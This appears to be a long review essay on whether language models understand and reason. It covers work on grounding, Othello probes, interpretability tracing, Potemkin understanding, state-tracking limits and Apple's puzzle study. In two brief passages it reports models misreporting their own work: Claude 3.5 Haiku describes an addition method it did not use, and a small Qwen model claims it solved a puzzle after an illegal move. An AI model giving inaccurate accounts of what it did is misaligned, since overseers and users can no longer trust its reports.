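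Premise 2 is also out of date. Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Agents run code and receive error messages. Bender and Koller limited their conclusion to systems trained on form alone, and they accepted that a system learning a programming language would get some evidence of meaning if its data included tests of what each program should do. So their argument applies more to pre-training on text than to a finished model of 2026.

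A model that is given images does not necessarily use them. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), a review of research comparing people and language models, describes a study that gave several models diagnostic quizzes from neurology journals. The quizzes were reworded so that the models were less likely to have seen them. Claude 3.5 scored 76.8 per cent both with and without the brain scans, so it seems to have relied on the written symptoms. In another study, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored over 90 per cent even with only the images, but those quizzes were not reworded and may have been in its training data.

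In the newspaper column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language*, Thorbecke notes that people often cite Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence that language is the best route to intelligent machines. Her case supports Bender and Koller at least as well, because by her own account she grasped what words were for when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Like LeCun's argument from the quantity of visual data, her case suggests that experience helps but doesn't show how much of it a learner needs.

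In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the critics their best-known phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. A stochastic parrot is a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using information about how likely they are to occur together, but "without any reference to meaning". The reasoning behind the phrase is roughly this:

1. A language model chooses words according to probabilities that it learned from text.
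2. It has no intention to communicate and no idea of its reader's state of mind.
3. People automatically look for a speaker's intention behind fluent language.
4. Therefore the meaning that people find in a model's text comes from the people.

Premise 3 is true, and it is a good reason not to judge understanding by fluency. Premise 1 is also true, but it doesn't establish how a network arrives at a probability. A network can count which words usually follow which, but one that reliably completes "4,817 × 362 =" has to calculate, since few such products appear in any text. The description combines two claims: that the output has no meaning, which is about grounding, and that the system only recombines what it has seen, which is about working models. Experiments can test the second claim.

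### Meaning without direct contact

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the octopus argument's first premise in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They think a word's meaning consists largely of how its concept relates to other concepts. To know what "uncle" means is to know how it relates to "brother", "parent" and "niece", and many words, such as "unicorn" and "nevertheless", refer to no object. A system trained only on text could learn such relations. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to decide whether it grasps meanings, because nobody can tell from its training data or objective.

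The weakness of this view is that the same web of relations can fit more than one world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. The two words would have the same relations as before, since each would still be the opposite of the other, but a robot that learned from the altered texts would turn the wrong way. A word's role in the web explains how a model can reason about uncles, but something else has to connect the model's words to particular things.

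Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest what this might be in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They draw on a philosophical tradition in which what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Many people's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind in fact discovered first. When they say "Peano", they still refer to Peano, because they picked up the name from others in a chain that leads back to him. An ant whose tracks in the sand happened to spell "Peano" would refer to nobody. A language model's training text consists of words that people used to talk about things, so its words have a history that the ant's tracks lack. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that there is good reason to think models can refer.

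The remaining question is whether a model belongs to the community of speakers in the way needed to inherit reference. A tape recorder's words also have a history, but the recorder itself doesn't refer to anything. Someone who takes up a name normally intends to use it as others do, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can have such an intention. Even if it can, a person can refer to elms without being able to tell one from a beech, so the reply may show that a model's words are grounded without showing that the model knows much about what they refer to.

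### A board inside a network

Othello allows a direct test of whether a network trained to predict sequences builds a working model. Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. Trapped discs change colour. If three squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and nothing, Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, that row would contain nothing to trap. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of the discs, which a list of moves does not include.

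Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received no rules and no picture of the board, only sequences of tokens, one for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. After training, its preferred next move in new games was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent when the researchers excluded from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

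To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers used a probe, a separate small program that tries to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. It works as follows:

1. The network processes part of a game, and the researchers record the 512 numbers that one layer computes for the latest move.
2. An ordinary program works out the real board from the same moves.
3. The probe trains on 80 per cent of these pairs, learning to predict from the 512 numbers whether each square is empty, black or white.
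4. The researchers test the probe on the other 20 per cent.

A two-layer probe got only 1.7 per cent of squares wrong when it read the seventh layer of the trained network, compared with 26.2 per cent for a network whose weights were still random. The difference shows that the trained network had learned to compute something about the board, and that the probe was not working out the board by itself.

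Simpler probes, which only compute weighted sums, never got their error rate below 20 per cent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) re-examined the same network and traced this to training the probes to label discs as black or white. The network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and simple probes can read the board in that form.

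A network could store the board without using it, so Li and colleagues also changed what it stored. They chose a target board that differed from the real one in a single disc. They then worked out how to adjust the 512 numbers so that the probe would report the target board:

new x = x − α × (the rate at which the probe's error changes with x)

Here x is the list of numbers, α sets the size of each step, and the error measures how far the probe's reading is from the target board. The researchers had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also take in information from earlier positions that still reflect the real board. The network's predicted moves then shifted towards those legal on the altered board, although the list of past moves had not changed, so the stored board helps to cause the predictions.

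This result is strong evidence against the claim that training on sequences can only produce surface statistics. It doesn't address grounding, because the network had no contact with real boards or discs. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the probing to several other language models, some of which were first trained on ordinary text. But a board game has few rules and a complete set of facts to track, unlike most of what people talk about.

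### Tracing steps in a commercial model

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for similar structure in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported their findings in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second network to imitate the model's layers using features, units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They drew a graph of which features influenced which as the model produced an answer, and checked parts of the graph by switching features on or off.

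In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two steps, although the model could have memorised the answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to activate Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento. In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote the second line, which led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens ahead.

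The model incorrectly described how it did addition. To add 36 and 59, it used one set of features to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to determine that the last digit must be 5, which together gave 95. But when someone asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual school method of carrying the one. That description seems to have come from explanations in its training text, so a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence about how it reasons.

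The tracing is good evidence of intermediate steps in the examples where it worked. However, Anthropic's researchers said they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the second network imitates only part of what the model does. The experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, and do not establish that the leading models of 2026 go through the same steps.

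### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the principle behind them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions in new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

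The simulation followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had learned anything like this, the researchers trained it further on a small number of true forces and had it predict the rest. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples. The predicted forces were poor. The researchers then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not contain the distance at all. When they gave a simple comparison method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered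 Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for orbits but not for other questions. They found something similar in networks they trained on Othello. When they trained these networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions contained errors but often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but less about details that didn't affect those moves.

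This qualifies the earlier Othello result but does not overturn it, because training on moves still helped the networks with new tasks. After the same further training, a transformer that had already learned Othello moves could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one that had not.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the orbit network's failure on the way its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The vectors for these tokens started out random, so they held no information about which intervals were neighbors, such as 3,500 and 3,501. The network had to learn the layout of space from examples. Liu and colleagues checked the released weights and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, which left it little chance of finding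 a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With the last 100, they represented the shape of the orbit, an ellipse, almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately. So the same kind of network can resemble either Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, or Newton, who explained them by a force.

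The test was easier than the original in one important way. Every simulated planet orbited a sun of the same mass, so the force depended on distance alone and the networks did not have to work out the mass from the motion. The reply still refutes any suggestion that transformers cannot represent a force. It also shows that accurate prediction does not require representing one, since the networks with the longer memory predicted orbits better than those that represented the force. A network trained only to predict may therefore never need the deeper law.

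Kepler's ellipses are also a kind of working model. We can use them to predict where a planet will be next year, but not what would happen if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. How much a system understands in this sense depends on the range of questions it can answer.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small trial with three commercial reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without being told that the values were forces, and had to predict the rest. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training text. Multiplying each known value by the square of the distance would also have given nearly the same number every time. But the trial covered only five solar systems, and nobody appears to have repeated it on models released in 2026.

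### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people rely on the assumption that someone who misunderstands a concept will misapply it consistently. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining haiku, writing them and marking other people's. A few good questions therefore show whether a person understands. If a machine can go wrong in ways that people don't, the same questions may not show whether it understands.

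*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for such failures and named them after the fake villages of Russian legend. It tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model had to define the concept, judge whether examples fitted it, produce its own example, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. In a separate check, each model judged examples it had produced itself. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but even after a correct definition they made the following errors.

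| Model | Wrong when judging examples | Wrong when producing examples | Wrong when editing examples | Rejected its own intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
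| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| All | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% (with two more models) |

Mancoridis and colleagues scale their error rates for judging examples, and for models judging their own examples, so that 1 means no better than guessing. This makes their figures twice the actual error rates. Their overall rate of 0.55 for judging examples means that models were wrong in 27.5 per cent of cases, though it is easy to misread as more than half.

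In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. In another, Claude wrote a question about third cousins and answered it correctly, but marked the answer as wrong when grading it in a separate session.

The study shows that a correct definition is poor evidence that these models can use a concept, but it is less convincing on two further claims. Mancoridis and colleagues say that the failures reflect conflicting versions of the same concept inside a model, but only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves often. DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, and it still failed more than half of the editing tasks. The researchers also say that no person who understood the concepts would answer this way, but they did not give people the same test. Some of the questions required spotting psychological biases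 in posts from an online forum, and someone who can define a bias might still disagree with the experts about whether a post shows it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on models released in 2026. The closest recent study is *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), which tested nine combinations of model and settings on trap questions. Each trap resembles a problem that a standard formula solves, but changes a condition so that the formula no longer applies. The weakest combination failed 36 per cent of the traps whose original version it could solve, and the strongest failed 3 per cent. Switching on reasoning reduced these failures for every model but did not eliminate them. On the clearest trap of one type, seven of the nine combinations returned exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted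 from the misapplied formula.

One failure in the environmental study closely resembles the Potemkin pattern. A model could correctly describe a quantity in its comments as an average over a layer, then treat it in the calculation as a flow at the surface. But the drop from 36 to 3 per cent suggests that the gap between knowing a method and knowing when to use it shrinks as models improve.

### Winning a debate and judging one

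*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2026) reports that language models can hold coherent debates and change people's minds, but cannot show that they understand what makes an argument good or whether it has supporting premises. The paper therefore questions whether persuading people requires understanding the argument.

In an earlier version of the paper, released as a preprint, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 debates, 38 between a person and a model and 13 between two models. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4, most of them with added rules for conducting a debate. The researchers also played audio versions of the debates to three groups of five listeners. Listeners in the group that did not know AI was involved reported changing their view 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent in the groups that knew.

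Five professional annotators then assessed the debates, marking for example whether each argument gave reasons and whether the reasons were relevant. Four other models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 MoE and DeepSeek-R1, did the same. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters because, if 90 per cent of arguments contain reasons, a judge who always answers "yes" agrees with the experts 90 per cent of the time but has a kappa of zero. The study used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.86. The highest average kappa between any model and the annotators was about 0.3, although GPT-4o reached 0.6 on whether reasons were consistent and relevant. The models often marked arguments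 as having no supporting reasons when the annotators thought they had some.

The models also favoured AI speakers when choosing a winner. On average, they chose the second speaker, usually an AI, in 62 per cent of debates, while the annotators did so in 37 per cent. This is weaker evidence of poor understanding than the marks for individual arguments, because the annotators agreed with one another only moderately about who had won (0.41).

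De Wynter and Yuan used different models as debaters and judges, to stop the judges from favouring their own text. The study therefore shows that some models can persuade and that others mark arguments badly, but it leaves a gap in the argument because it does not show both in the same model. Marking arguments on a scale chosen by other people is also a separate skill. The annotators had practised it in a trial round, and two of the models often failed to follow the required format. The preprint's models all date from before 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

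### Differences between people and models

Lappin thinks recent research refutes both extremes in the dispute. He says language models are not stochastic parrots, because they recognise grammatical structures and relations of meaning well beyond those in their training text. But he also thinks they reason mainly by sophisticated pattern recognition, and do much worse on problems unlike those they trained on. His claim about language has better support than his claim about reasoning, because several of the reasoning studies he cites tested BERT, a small Google model from 2018, or other models that developers have long replaced.

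In one of the newer studies that Lappin reviews, people and five models, including Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o, wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The researchers scored the stories for coherence, using measures such as how consistently characters reappeared. People averaged 0.50 and the models between 0.32 and 0.45. The human stories were also harder to predict word by word. Lappin suggests that the human stories may reflect deeper understanding. The differences may also come from chatbots' later training, which rewards clear and predictable answers, so the comparison does not isolate understanding.

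People and models also respond differently to irrelevant information. When people rated how natural a sentence sounded, seeing an unrelated picture first made almost no difference, but the same picture moved the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. A transformer keeps the picture in its context window, while people seem to set it aside. This difference in how they process language is not obviously a failure to understand the sentence.

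Another apparent failure disappeared when researchers changed the test. In the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to connect the verb with "man", across the words in between, to choose "holds" over "hold". In 2022, researchers found that several transformers, including versions of GPT-2, were almost perfect on shorter sentences of this type but did worse than chance on longer ones like this. People generally handle the longer ones better than those models did. Lampinen noticed that the people in such experiments had received instructions but the models had not. He gave two versions of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, two example sentences before each question. The smaller version, with 7 billion weights, then did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every type of sentence.

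## Whether language models can reason flexibly

Flexible reasoning means solving problems that differ in form or content from the ones a person or system has practised. It is not needed to recall an answer, apply a remembered method to a standard case, or carry out a known procedure for many steps without error. For example, a pocket calculator can divide 12-digit numbers correctly but cannot determine whether a word problem calls for division. A good mathematician can determine this but may make a mistake in the division itself.

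Critics and defenders of language models often argue over tests that mix these abilities. A model may fail to write out 1,000 correct moves but still be able to solve a new problem. It may also solve a famous problem only because it remembers the solution.

### The limit on answering at once

A shell game illustrates one proven limit on how transformers reason. Five cups stand in a row, and someone swaps them two at a time.

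| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Places 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Places 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Places 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

A person can follow the swaps by keeping the current order in mind and updating it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains why a transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read the list cannot do this for lists of every length. It has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential steps, however many swaps the list contains.

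Some problems of this kind are easy to solve in a few steps. To find out whether a light is on after 1,000 flips of a switch, a network can count all the flips in parallel and check whether the total is odd. The order of the flips doesn't matter, whereas the order in which cups are swapped can change the result. Even so, the problem with four cups reduces to a fixed number of counting steps. Nobody knows how to do this with five cups, and most specialists believe it is impossible.

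The proof therefore rests on several assumptions:

1. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is.
2. The numbers inside the network have limited precision, which grows only slowly with the length of the text.
3. The model answers immediately, without writing any intermediate steps.
4. Two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve the problems in TC⁰, while those in NC¹ may need more layers as the input grows.

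The first three describe a real model fairly well when it answers immediately. The fourth is a widely held but unproven conjecture.

The theorem also applies only to a network that must be right on lists of every length, so it doesn't rule out a network that handles long lists up to some limit. A network could combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combine neighbouring pairs of those, and so on. Doubling the list's length adds only one round, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps and 20 for more than a million. A model with dozens of layers might be able to handle quite long lists if it had learned this method in training.

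In ordinary text, a model can often avoid the problem. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that transformers can look back at their whole input, so they can often retrieve the answer instead of tracking each change. If a character in a story moves a coat from the hall to the kitchen and then to the car, the model only has to find the last sentence in which the coat was moved. Swaps are harder because "Alice and Carl trade coins" does not state which coin Alice now has.

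A person who had to answer at a glance would fail too. People work through the swaps one at a time, and most would want paper for a list of several hundred. On short lists they have an advantage over a standard transformer, because they can go through several steps silently before answering, while the transformer has to write tokens to get more steps.

### What written steps change

If a model writes down the new order after each swap, it only has to read the latest order and apply the next swap, which a fixed number of layers can do. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, about ten steps for 1,000 swaps, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can track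 the cups and solve any other problem in which a system moves between a fixed set of states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that also grows as a fixed power of the length.

These results show what a model could do with the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal did not show that training would find those weights, and they used an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. Very long chains may also be impractical to run. But given these results, the theorem is no longer an objection to models that write out their steps, as all the leading reasoning models do.

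A model that writes out its steps may not be using them, since it could already have the answer. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this by removing the chain of thought before the model gave its answer. They first trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible rearrangements and up to 128 moves. With a chain, the networks solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased the chain or replaced it with filler, accuracy fell to chance, one in 60. Networks trained to answer without a chain did well only on short lists of moves, and those with more layers could handle longer lists, as the theory predicts.

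He and colleagues then tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy, because the model could still find the answer among them, but shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain.

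Part of the drop on competition problems occurs because a finished chain usually states the answer. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer. The experiment is good evidence that these models work out their answers in the chain, but weaker evidence about how many of the problems a model could solve if its developers had trained it to answer immediately.

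### Long shuffles in current models

Leading models still fail on long shuffles. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, which has four kinds of problem. In the easiest, each variable gets a value once and keeps it. In the next, later values replace earlier ones. In the third, a variable changes by a given amount, as in "add 5 to x", and starts again from zero when it reaches a maximum. In the hardest, two variables swap values.

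Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6, Sol and Luna, did well on the two easier kinds of problem. On the two harder kinds, their accuracy fell to chance once the problems were between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

The theorem does not explain all of these failures. The commercial models also failed on the third kind of problem, which one of the idealised transformers analysed in the StateBench paper can solve. A model that wrote down every new state would avoid the theorem's limit, but it would still have to carry out a long procedure exactly, copying and updating thousands of lines without error. A program of a few lines does this perfectly. The failures matter most when a model has to predict what a long piece of code will do without running it. The researchers examined samples of real code and found many in which a change at almost any step could affect the result,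 as in the harder StateBench problems.

Changing the network's design helps with some of these problems. The researchers trained several small networks on sequences of up to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers did worse as the sequences got longer, even on the easiest kind. Networks with a recurrent component, which carries a running state from one token to the next, were perfect or nearly so on the first three kinds at every length. Changing one feature removed the failure, which is strong evidence that the present design limits transformers on these problems. But on swaps, even the best recurrent networks stayed accurate only up to about ten times the training length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a language model with 7 billion weights that mixes attention with a recurrent component. The model did no better than chance on the swaps in StateBench, so ordinary training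 on text may not teach a model to solve a problem even when its design makes a solution possible.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid standard mathematics tests, whose problems may have been in the training data, so they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. A simulator checked every move.

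One of them was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

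Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle roughly doubles the number of moves required, although the rule for choosing the next move stays the same. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river with limits on who may be together. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at every level of difficulty.

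On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did about as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models collapsed, those models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made almost no difference.

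Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. Headlines were stronger, and many readers took the paper as proof that language models cannot reason. But the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of flexible reasoning, whether a model passes or fails. Many programming courses teach the solution, so a model may simply remember the method, and with many disks the hard part is carrying it out.

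Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, a single mistake ruins the solution, and each move takes about ten tokens. The figures are then as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

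A model can thus fail on 12 disks even when it has the right method. But occasional slips do not fully explain Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, so if it had made slips at a steady rate, it should have solved most puzzles with eight. It solved almost none. Its first mistake with ten disks often came after about 100 moves, yet with 12 disks it came before move 50. As the stack grew, either each move became harder or the model worked less carefully.

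The river puzzle gives better support for Apple's scepticism. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it usually went wrong by about the fourth move of the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of the river puzzle are rarer on the web and so appeared less often in the models' training data. If they are right, familiarity affected the results more than the length of the solution did, as one would expect from a system that depends heavily on practice.

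### The critics and the replication

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which he says Claude Opus wrote. He argued that the collapse came from the design of the test. The list of moves for 13 or more disks would not fit into 64,000 tokens. Some models also stopped early, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the models had still received no credit on those problems.

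The objection about the river-crossing puzzles was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They said their main findings still held because the collapse began at three pairs and at seven or eight disks. Lawsen's own calculation shows that token limits cannot explain those failures. Abbreviation cannot explain them either, because a model that was only abbreviating would stop rather than write a wrong move, and with eight disks the first illegal move came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves.

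Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he made too few attempts for a reliable estimate. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam that tests whether she can do an integral by hand. They have a point, because writing a famous program from memory is recall, but their own test of writing out 255 moves by a known rule is execution, so neither test measures how a model handles a problem it has not practised.

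Apple's finding that giving models the solution procedure did not help is also weaker than it sounds. The Tower of Hanoi prompt contained the standard method, but the checkers prompt contained only a general search, which tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck. A model following that search still had to do nearly all the work of finding the solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, to rule out long answers as the cause of failure. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse, struggling with as few as four. The pair rarely broke the rules but often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly.

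Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases of the river puzzle. Gemini could get 100 pairs across when the boat held four people. That case is easy despite its size, because two pairs can always cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, and these two trips repeat until everyone is over. The hard cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, so the solver had to split the pairs up in the right order. Gemini used the most tokens and failed most often on these. But it had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had begun to collapse, so at least that failure was specific to particular models.

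Another weakness is that Apple did not test people. Datatechvibe's *Apple Says AI Models Collapse When Facing Hard Puzzles* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, pointed out that many people also fail with eight disks. But people who fail usually know that they have lost track, whereas a model may report success. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small Qwen model with 4 billion weights tried to solve the puzzle with seven disks, which takes at least 127 moves. It put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 at move 23, and after 63 moves it reported that all the disks had arrived, an error it could have detected by counting its moves.

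### Familiar problems with changed details

A more direct way to test flexibility is to take a problem that a model can solve and change something about it. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with school word problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Most models did somewhat worse when the researchers changed only the names and numbers. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65 percentage points, and by 17.5 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. For example, one problem asked how many kiwis a man had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

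Children make similar mistakes. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most pupils added the numbers or combined them in some other way. They had learned in mathematics lessons that problems have answers and that the numbers given are meant to be used. A model trained on thousands of word problems may have picked up the same inflexible habit.

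*GSM-Symbolic* tested models that developers have since replaced. The trap questions in the 2026 study of environmental calculations are better evidence about current systems, and they rarely misled the strongest one tested.

StateBench also changes the form of a problem without changing its content, presenting the same sequence of updates as computer code, spreadsheet entries, painted cubes, people moving between rooms, coloured lights, or numbers hidden in an essay. The open models with up to 7 billion weights were much better at some of these forms than others. On the easiest problems, the smallest models were nearly perfect when they had to find numbers in an essay but close to guessing when the same problems involved spreadsheet cells, a change that would hardly matter to someone who understood the task.

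In their workshop account, Fellous and colleagues describe language models as still fragile on many cognitive tasks, because small changes that do not affect people do affect the models. Good evidence supports this for small models and for the commercial models of 2024. For the strongest models of 2026, the trap study suggests that such failures have become uncommon on technical problems with a clear answer, though one study in one field can't establish this for reasoning in general.

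### New mathematics

Success on research mathematics is evidence that models can do more than reproduce practised solutions. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems, written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved.

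The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between and reduced this tier from 50 problems to 43. But a rise from 5 to nearly 100 per cent is far too large for the corrections to explain. OpenAI also paid for much of the benchmark's development and has had access to many of its problems. An important difference from open research is that the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers.

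The Erdős problems come closer to open research. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found solutions in published papers he did not know about. This was useful, but the model had retrieved the solutions rather than derived them.

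A stronger case followed in January 2026, when the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved problem 728 more or less on their own, after some feedback on a first attempt. The tools also produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody found the same result in earlier work, although Tao noted that similar results with similar proofs existed.

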